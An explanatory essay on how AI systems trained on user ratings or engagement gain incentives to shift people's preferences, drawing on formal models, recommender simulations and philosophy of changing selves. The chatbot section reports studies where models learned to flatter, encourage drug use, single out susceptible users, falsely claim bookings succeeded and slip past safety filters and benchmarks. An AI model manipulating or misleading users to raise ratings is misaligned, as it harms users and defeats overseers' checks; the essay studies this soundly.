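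Bob ends up far more satisfied, but that justifies the system's choice only if scores from two different cognitive states share a common scale and it makes sense to add them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. To prevent the change over ten steps, he would have to score the first step below −800. If he can inflate his scores this way, so can the conspiracy theorist he would become, and each could keep exaggerating to outweigh the other forever.

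Carroll and colleagues also describe a person who prefers inaction to influence, both before and after the system influences them. Before, they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterward, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over two steps, inaction throughout earns 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 25. The system therefore influences the person, even though they always prefer inaction, because being influenced raises every score they give by 20.

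Under the earlier definition of the static-preference assumption, Alice's preferences haven't changed, because the gap between the two options is always 5. A reward model fitted to comparisons between pairs of answers would not reflect the extra 20 points, but star ratings would. An assistant could raise its average rating by putting Alice in a more generous mood without giving her better answers.

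### Scoring by the preferences people started with

Developers could instead measure Bob's preferences once and use them to score every later step. This is close to fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. If they take the measurement while Bob is in his natural state, the best policy leaves him alone.

If the user's preferences are measured when he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy theories will always score +100 and doing nothing will always score −100, whatever he later thinks. If a friend then talks him out of his beliefs, the best policy is to draw him back in, even though he would now score that at −100. This lock-in arises because the assistant gains by reversing the user's change of mind, whereas in the model by Tomašev and colleagues it arose because the assistant was slow to learn about its user.

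Retraining may not help. Suppose Bob has a 1% chance each day of giving up his beliefs, and the system wins him back the day after he does. He will be a sceptic on only about 1% of days, so developers who measure his preferences once a month will nearly always find a conspiracy theorist and fit the same objective again. Their data will be recent and accurate, but it won't show that the system is keeping Bob's preferences where they are.

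Scoring by initial preferences can also move people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one. He then finds he hates the life and scores it at −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original reward function still rewards it. Some people would accept unhappiness for poetry, but an AI with this objective would hold Derek to the choice however much he regretted it.

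### Why no planning horizon is safe

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. With a horizon of two, a system scored by Bob's current preferences would leave him alone, which may seem like a reason for developers to keep horizons short.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports part of this conclusion. It covers a simplified DR-MDP with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function and can switch permanently to the other. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the system scores each step by the person's preferences at that step and its horizon is long enough, every optimal policy will make the person switch.

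The reason is that the loss from changing someone is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. If influence loses $C$ in total and gains $g$ per step, its advantage over $H$ steps is roughly $gH - C$, which eventually becomes positive for any $g > 0$. With a loss of 100 and a gain of 0.01 per step, influence breaks even after 10,000 steps. Bob's case is not strictly covered, because his change is reversible, but the arithmetic is the same. The advantage of influencing him is $90H - 200$, which is positive from the third step.

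The theorem describes optimal policies, but a real system still has to find one. If changing someone's mind takes 50 conversations, a system trained on sequences of ten can't learn to do it. A short horizon therefore rules out some kinds of influence and keeps others from increasing the system's total reward.

Clickbait shows why a short horizon can also be worse. It attracts more clicks at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose that, with a trusting reader, ordinary news scores 2 and clickbait scores 3, while anything shown to a disillusioned reader scores 1. A system that considers only the next step will choose clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait scores 12 in total, while showing news until the last step and then clickbait scores 21. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead might also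 learn to addict its users. Carroll and colleagues raise this as a possibility and did not observe it.

Some kinds of influence give a higher total reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one example from the same paper, influence takes two steps, with a reward of −10 at each, followed by rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence is the better strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tried horizons of 5 and 20 would see no problem at either, and might then choose 10 as a compromise.

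It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. For example, a recommender may pick one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its predictions come from past sessions, so they reflect the later recommendations in those sessions, even though the recommender seems to look only one step ahead. Each time developers deploy the recommender and retrain it on the new sessions, they carry out one round of a standard method for long-horizon planning. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining would lead to the policy that produces the longest sessions if the predictions were accurate enough. In practice, inaccurate predictions, changing users and rules that add variety could all weaken this effect.

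How far ahead the user plans also matters. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment* (2025) models a user who chooses her responses partly to teach an algorithm what she wants. If she plans further ahead than a threshold, which depends on her type, she can steer the algorithm towards her own interests. Otherwise, the algorithm steers her towards its objective. For example, she might have to skip videos she would enjoy tonight to get better ones next month. This burden is much lower if she can signal strong disinterest through a small, visible effort, such as clicking a button that brings her no immediate benefit.

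### Recommenders trained on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the incentive on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a recommender with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement, then compared it with one penalised for causing preference changes outside a range they considered safe. They scored the recommendations by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations stood in for how people would change without interference.

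| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender did better on the measure a company would normally see. But its score came almost entirely from users whose tastes had changed, and the same recommendations had almost no value when judged by those users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but users would have approved of the resulting recommendations by all three standards.

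These results used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which no company has. The researchers also trained a penalised recommender on a model of users learned from past behaviour. It scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures, so the method did not need the true rules, but it did need past data that showed how users respond to different recommendations.

CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said the study revealed that certain recommenders "try to manipulate user preferences". This goes too far as a description of commercial systems, because the researchers had programmed the simulated users to be influenceable. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the study, had argued earlier that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks change people to make them more predictable. The forum user zdgroff called this a bold claim and asked for evidence in *Is there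 evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). The simulations show that a capable recommender would exploit users whose tastes were easy to change, but they can't establish how easily real users' tastes change.

An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), notes that even recommenders that do not plan ahead can cause systematic, undesirable preference shifts.

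### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

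The conversations were of four kinds. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others wanted agreement with their political views. A third group wanted help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. The remaining users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, agree with extreme political views, and claim that bookings had gone through when they hadn't. When users were undecided, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, so more of those users chose it. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

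Most of this was feedback gaming, in which the model got good ratings by harmful means without needing to change what people wanted. The users with harmful habits already wanted encouragement, and those conversations lasted only one turn. The undecided users are the closest parallel to Bob. The model influenced their decision, the simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

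The researchers then made only some users susceptible. In the therapy-style conversations, these users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and gave harmful answers only to them. It also did this when the background didn't describe them as gullible. In a talk about the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), Carroll gave the example of a user called Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the AI's memory.

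A simple calculation shows why 2% of users can be enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everybody changes the average by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to do it. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02 with nothing to offset the gain, so a model that could identify them could learn to do that. The harm would also be easy to miss, because someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

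Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original. Using paid labellers gives some protection against targeting, because the model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on labellers in general.

### What the safeguards did

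Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But the models did better on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the safeguard was working.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings but did not solve the problem, whether the filter used a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded,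 but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but those who decide not to travel may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This might suggest that the model intended to manipulate people for their own good, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and they draw no firm conclusion. Either way, reading the reasoning would not have been a reliable way to catch harmful advice, because the reasoning sounded well meant.

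The experiment involved no real users, partly because deploying such models would have been unethical. Its conversations were also short. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so they did not test the theorem's prediction about long horizons. Llama 3 is an old model, and current ones may be better at resisting this kind of training or at finding ways to exploit it.

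The closest real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but the evidence shows a general rise in flattery, not that the model singled out susceptible people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found another danger: when a model is retrained on users' ratings, a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make it give false information to everyone. Competition may add to the pressure on developers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how language models become misaligned when they compete for an audience.

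### Influence that people want

An obvious objection is that all useful advice influences people. If Alice learns that a restaurant's food is salty, she will rank it lower, and nobody would want an assistant that withheld this from her. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools aim to teach children fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They argue that no system that structures people's choices can be neutral.

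An assistant can't avoid influencing a user's preferences by asking questions instead of giving advice. The post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a person and an AI making dinner together. The AI asks what the person would like, and a passing remark about which dish is healthier or more popular may change the answer. People also have to see an AI's answers in order to judge them. A LessWrong investigation of when AI systems have an incentive to manipulate beliefs expresses doubt that anyone could completely prevent an AI's output from affecting people's beliefs while still letting them give useful feedback.

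Carroll and colleagues accept the objection and illustrate it with Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has exercised. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and +100 for later ones. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of radicalising Bob, but no rule based only on these scores can treat the two cases differently.

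When an AI has an incentive to influence a person, training will favour changing that person whether or not the change is good for them. The incentive is therefore not proof of wrongdoing. It matters less for a tutor whose reward depends on a well-designed exam, because the easiest way to raise the score is usually to teach. It matters more when the reward is the user's satisfaction, because an assistant can increase that by helping the user, soothing them or lowering their expectations.

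Manipulation is a narrower idea than influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is especially hard to establish for an AI system, which may manipulate people even if its designers never meant it to.

Recent tests look at behaviour instead of intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. The distinction is useful because a manipulative tactic can fail, and an honest argument can change someone's mind. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation by leading models varied widely between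 scenarios, and that the highest rates required prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation. It concludes that the behaviour it measured is unlikely to cause substantial harm in the near term. Telling the models that their performance mattered made no difference, which is some reassurance about prompts but not about training on ratings, because training changes the model itself.

### What would have happened without the AI?

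The definition of influence also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. A recommender, for example, has to show something. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations as their baseline. In the clickbait example, the 2024 paper treats ordinary news as the default because a site that ranked posts by upvotes would probably show it, but describes the choice as somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing people ordinary news would count as influence. For a chatbot, inaction might mean refusing to answer, giving the answer last year's model would have given, or leaving the user to ask a friend.

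The definition doesn't measure how large or harmful a change is, either. Any difference in the probabilities counts, whether it affects one user in a million or all of them. What people would have come to want without the AI is also not always better. Suppose Alice would have given up her diet just as quickly without the assistant. By this definition, the assistant that soothed her out of it did not influence her, but one that helped her keep to it, as she had asked, would have.

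## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose developers could perfectly simulate how Alice would rate anything her assistant did, today or in ten years, and how each conversation would change her. They would learn that when Alice asks for help with her diet, she condemns an assistant that soothes her into giving it up, but that she approves of the assistant once it has done so. They would still have to decide which of her judgements to act on.

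Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Their analysis assumes that developers know all those preferences and how each action changes them, so more data would not remove the ambiguity.

If a single true reward function lies behind all of Alice's changing judgements, developers would have to find it by correcting every bias in her feedback or bringing her into a state of mind that had none. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either is possible, partly because earlier work showed that people's behaviour is not, in general, enough to distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make. Developers could instead make Alice's state of mind an input to the reward model, like the date. But she can judge the same step differently in different states of mind, so they would still have to choose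 which judgement to use. The rest is then ordinary engineering, because Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice turns the problem into one with a fixed reward function.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences should count. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the reward a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The person starts in state $\theta_0$ and ends in state $\theta_H$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

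| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in retrospect |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The system should gain nothing by changing later judgements |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$ | People should develop as they would have without the AI |
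| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Present satisfaction is a safe guide if influence is impossible |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | One state of mind is the right judge |
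| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must satisfy the two conditions below | No version of the person should end up worse off than if the AI did nothing |

In the earlier example, the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist under the real-time objective, and under the initial objective it drew him back into his beliefs after he had given them up. The final objective rewards influence even sooner. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories just once, he becomes a believer and scores that step at 100, whereas he would score doing nothing at 10. Influencing him therefore scores higher from the first step, compared with the third under the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

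The natural-shift objective doesn't reward a system for winning people over, but it also ignores the harm of putting them off. In the clickbait example, a trusting reader scored news at 2 and clickbait at 3, while a disillusioned reader scored everything at 1. Readers who had seen only news would still be trusting, so the objective uses a trusting reader's scores. Ten rounds of clickbait then total 30 and ten rounds of news total 20, so the system serves clickbait. Its actual readers become disillusioned after the first round, and their own scores total 12. A myopic system also serves clickbait, and it loses the benefits of planning.

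The constrained real-time objective requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the paper's examples, this means the system does nothing. It does not encourage Diana to exercise, and an assistant could not tell Alice a fact about her health if knowing it would change what she wanted. The privileged objective is only as good as the choice of $\theta^*$, so developers would have to choose between Bob's two states of mind before they could use it.

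ParetoUD combines two conditions. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every state } \theta \text{ the person could reach.}$$

The policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

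### The would-be poet

Derek, the would-be poet in Parfit's example, is a hard case for the initial objective because he accepted his future unhappiness in advance. An AI that keeps encouraging him is doing what he originally wanted, but by the time he is unhappy, he no longer wants to be a poet.

Under the final objective, the best policy is to encourage Derek at every step except the last, when the AI does nothing. His old ambition then returns, and judged by that ambition, his whole unhappy career scores well. Under the natural-shift objective, the AI also pushes him into poetry, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition and never tested it. Under the real-time objective, which did badly with Bob, the AI leaves Derek alone.

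Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to push Derek into poetry, but they say that this is a normative judgment and that readers may object. Someone who admires artists who suffered for their work would probably disagree with them.

### Three of the rules applied to Alice

Suppose an assistant interacts with Alice once a day for ten days. When she first asks for help, she scores a day of encouragement at 3, a day of soothing at −5, and a day of accurate answers to her questions about food at 1. Only soothing changes her preferences. After being soothed, she scores encouragement at −2, soothing at 6, and accurate answers at 1. She scores doing nothing at 0 both before and after.

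| What the assistant does for ten days | Total by original Alice | Total by soothed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages her diet | 30 | −20 |
| Soothes her | −50 | 60 |
| Answers questions accurately | 10 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the initial objective, the assistant encourages her diet for ten days, even if she changes her mind on the second day for good reasons of her own. With the final objective, it soothes her, because the Alice it has produced gives it 60, while an unchanged Alice would give it at most 30. ParetoUD excludes both encouragement and soothing, since each leaves one Alice worse off than doing nothing. Of the four options in the table, it selects accurate answers.

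That result is attractive, but other policies also pass ParetoUD. Three days of encouragement and seven of accurate answers would score 16 with the original Alice and 1 with the soothed Alice. Developers would need some other reason to choose between this mixture and ten days of accurate answers, since both pass.

ParetoUD also counts preferences a person may never have. Alice would dislike encouragement only if the assistant had soothed her, yet that possible dislike counts against encouragement from the start. The more states of mind a system could induce, the more possible preferences can rule out its help. For Bob, Derek and Diana, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

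### Past and future selves

Philosophers have asked similar questions about people choosing for themselves. One theory of well-being holds that a life goes better the more it fulfils the person's desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that if this theory treats all times alike, people should try to fulfil their past desires, even ones they have lost for good. Someone who longed to drive trains at the age of six would have a reason to retrain at 40. Parfit finds this implausible and concludes that anyone who accepts the desire theory should stop treating all times alike.

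By this argument, if Alice has stopped caring about her diet for good, her old wish gives her no reason to keep to it. But she told the assistant to refuse *future* requests, so she meant the instruction to apply when she no longer felt like following it. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford presentation, separates conditional desires, which a person wants fulfilled only if they still have them, from unconditional ones. The six-year-old's wish was probably conditional, and Alice's was not. The philosopher H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling an unconditional past desire still adds to a person's well-being, although the presentation argues that desire theorists must reject this view. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires that people no longer care about.

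If a desire no longer counts once the user has lost it, an AI assistant can free itself from an instruction by making the user lose the desire behind it.

Parfit also tests whether timing matters for pain. A patient wakes up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are equally painful while they last, and a drug erases the memory afterwards. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because the pain would be over. An AI that gave every hour of the patient's life equal weight would favor the one-hour operation. If the patient's preference is reasonable, timing sometimes matters, and an objective that weights all steps equally will sometimes conflict with what a reasonable person wants at every moment from then on.

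Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. If the original Alice has a weight of $w$ and the soothed Alice $1-w$, encouragement over the ten days is worth $50w-20$, soothing $60-110w$, and accurate answers 10. Soothing is worth the most if the original Alice has less than about 45% of the weight, encouragement if she has more than 60%, and accurate answers in between.

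The choice now depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but they point out that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may never finish a plan. Alice might give her original self 70% on Monday and ask for encouragement, then give it 40% on Friday and cancel. The theory also needs the two Alices to score on a common scale. Doubling every score from the soothed Alice would leave her ranking of the options unchanged but raise the two thresholds to 62.5% and 75%. Pettigrew wrote about people making their own decisions, whereas an assistant applying the theory for Alice could score higher by persuading her to change the weights.

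L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests that some choices may not allow any such calculation. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Derek cannot know what a poet's life is like until he lives it, and by then he will judge it by different values. Carroll and colleagues report Paul's conclusion that people have no rational basis for decisions that change them in this way.

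This seems too strong. Someone who talks to a dozen poets before leaving a job has surely chosen better than someone who tosses a coin. An AI could do better still by telling Derek how thousands of similar people felt ten years after making the change. But a weaker version of Paul's argument still holds. An AI could use such data to predict whether Derek will be satisfied, but the data wouldn't settle whether his satisfaction should outweigh his ambition. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul in arguing against freezing people's values, because an AI that holds people to their current values may keep them from experiences that would have changed those values. However, Paul's argument gives an AI no better reason to push people into such experiences than to keep them away.

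### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed looking past what people ask for to what they would want under better conditions. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Harder cases need more extrapolation. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Under the full proposal, a very powerful AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together for longer, and it would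 act where those wishes agreed.

Three measures describe what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. If the clinic mixed up Alice's test results, the distance is short, since she would change her order as soon as someone told her. Predicting whether she would give up burgers after a year of reading philosophy involves more distance and more spread.

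Yudkowsky would give people's distant future selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. For example, a very long extrapolation might show that people would probably come to treasure cheesecake for reasons they cannot now understand. That may be a good reason not to destroy all cheesecake, but it is a poor reason to make everyone eat it. This suggests that Alice's assistant should warn her about choices she will predictably regret, but should not reorganise her life around the tastes she would have if she were wiser.

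The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it is extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge. Even one person's values may not converge. Alice may reach different conclusions if she spends her year of reflection with a cardiologist than if she spends it with a chef. Yudkowsky proposes that in cases like this the AI should ask its programmers, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. That is sensible before remaking the world, but less useful when Alice is ordering lunch, because the delay also affects what she eats.

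Someone also has to decide when an extrapolation of a person's wishes may override that person's protest. Yudkowsky holds that between friends, Fred's decision is final if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. But he thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions. If a genie granted Fred a fatal wish because Fred had told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would not call that help. An AI that may overrule Fred in such cases needs to predict correctly what he would want, and nobody can check the prediction because the extrapolated Fred doesn't exist.

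The essay's distinction between short and long extrapolations is still useful, although, according to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. A current language model can easily guess what a better-informed Alice would want. When the extrapolation is short, the model can test its guess by giving her the information and asking what she wants.

### When is a change legitimate?

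If a person's later preferences should sometimes count, developers need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a test in a 2019 paper on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects are better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. The soothed Alice and Bob the conspiracy theorist both pass, because successful manipulation also changes the preferences people use to judge it. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew made this criticism in 2022 and proposed a stricter rule, under which people must approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends that rule to long sequences of actions and to every state a person could reach.

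Requiring approval before and after would protect Bob and Alice, but it seems to forbid nudging Diana, who doesn't want to hear about exercise while she is tired. Pettigrew separates what people value at a given moment from their overall judgement, which also gives weight to their other selves, and requires them to approve only in their overall judgement. Diana may dislike the nudge while she is lying on the couch and still admit that she would be glad of it, but if she doesn't admit this, the rule forbids the nudge.

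Another test is whether the person chose with good information. This works when new beliefs caused the change, as with Alice's test results. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it fails for what they call genuine value change. People's values can drift, or people may change them deliberately, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. Their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the test gives no reason to favour either. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Someone who has never had the chance to study may sincerely say they don't want to, and more facts might not change that.

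Perhaps, then, the test should be whether anyone manipulated the person. This test considers how the preference changed, so nobody has to say which preferences are better. However, an assistant could soothe Alice using only true statements, such as that one burger does little harm, that stress is also bad for the heart, and that many people abandon their diets. If training selected these remarks because they raised her ratings, she has a fair complaint, even though none of them deceived her. A change can also be bad for the person without any manipulation, as when someone slowly loses interest in their friends.

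Each test catches cases that the others miss, so a developer could reasonably use all three as warning signs. To apply them, the developer needs evidence of how a preference changed and, as the kidney-allocation study showed, may not be able to tell from choices alone whether people reflected or just got tired.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran turn similar ideas into limits on what an AI may do. Under their approach, called constructive alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over time but must satisfy five constraints:

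- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values: $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$, where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict in situation $s_t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later conflict.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would prefer events to have gone differently: $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$, where $\tau$ is the course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's final preferences.
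- **Bounded influence** limits how far the system moves the person's preferences.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors behind those preferences do not grow on average: $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$, where $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is the error in belief $b$ at time $t$.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** asks the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

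Soothing Alice could satisfy several of these. She endorses the result in the end. If the assistant used only true statements, her factual errors need not have grown. Her inner conflict may even have fallen, because she no longer wants both burgers and a healthy diet. Much of the burden therefore falls on bounded influence, which compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

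$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) < \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between preferences, $B$ is the total influence budget, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at each step.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much Alice cares about her health. It stays at 0.8 under the baseline, and the budget is 1. In the first week the assistant lowers the number to 0.7, where it stays. The gap of 0.1 counts again every week, so the budget is used up after ten weeks even though the assistant changed her only once. A drop to 0.3 that lasted two weeks would use up the same amount. The sum therefore penalises lasting changes most, including lasting improvements.

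In the formula, $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far Alice may be from the baseline, however slowly she got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise her concern for her health to 1 or lower it to 0.6 would have a measured influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares whole probability distributions. Kanwal and Tran offer their formulas as a starting point, and better ones could correct these faults.

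Deciding who sets the baseline and the limits is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction. The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on an assistant. If the baseline is no intervention, an assistant uses up the budget by helping Alice keep to a diet she would otherwise have dropped. If the baseline is a human dietitian who would have kept her on the diet, the assistant uses up the budget by soothing her instead.

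A developer whose revenue depends on engagement has a reason to choose a loose limit on influence and a baseline that makes its assistant look good. Alice could set both herself, but if her first choice is binding, her initial preferences take priority over her later ones, and if she can revise it at any time, an assistant can soothe her into raising the limit. A regulator could cap influence for everyone, though a cap that suits a news app may be wrong for a therapy chatbot. The least bad option may be to let users choose their own limits within a regulator's cap, with a delay before they can loosen them. Alice's earlier preferences would still prevail during the delay.

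### Norms for assistants instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to search for the right preferences, because people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and satisfying a preference is not worthwhile in itself. They think a system that serves someone in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant.

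They point out that RLHF already works roughly like this. Labellers judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless rather than reporting what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it uses the standard to decide what to do with that knowledge.

In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request where appropriate, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

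In the same paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why such an assistant should not simply maximise a reward that depends on the user's current instruction. The total reward is $\sum_t R(s_t,c_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $c_t$ is the instruction in force at step $t$, and the assistant can raise it by getting the user to give easier instructions. If ordering burgers earned a reward of 3 and supporting a diet earned 1, the assistant would gain by talking Alice out of her diet. They suggest building systems that have preferences only between outcomes with the same sequence of instructions, so that the systems have no reason to favour one sequence over another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

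A defender of preferences can reply that the assistant's role leaves the hardest part of Alice's case open. A good assistant respects her values over her passing requests, but also lets her values change in acceptable ways. The developers are therefore left with their original question of whether her order is a passing request or a sign of an acceptable change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the norms. People may disagree about them, and norms change, so a standard that developers learn once and never revise can go out of date, as a record of preferences can.

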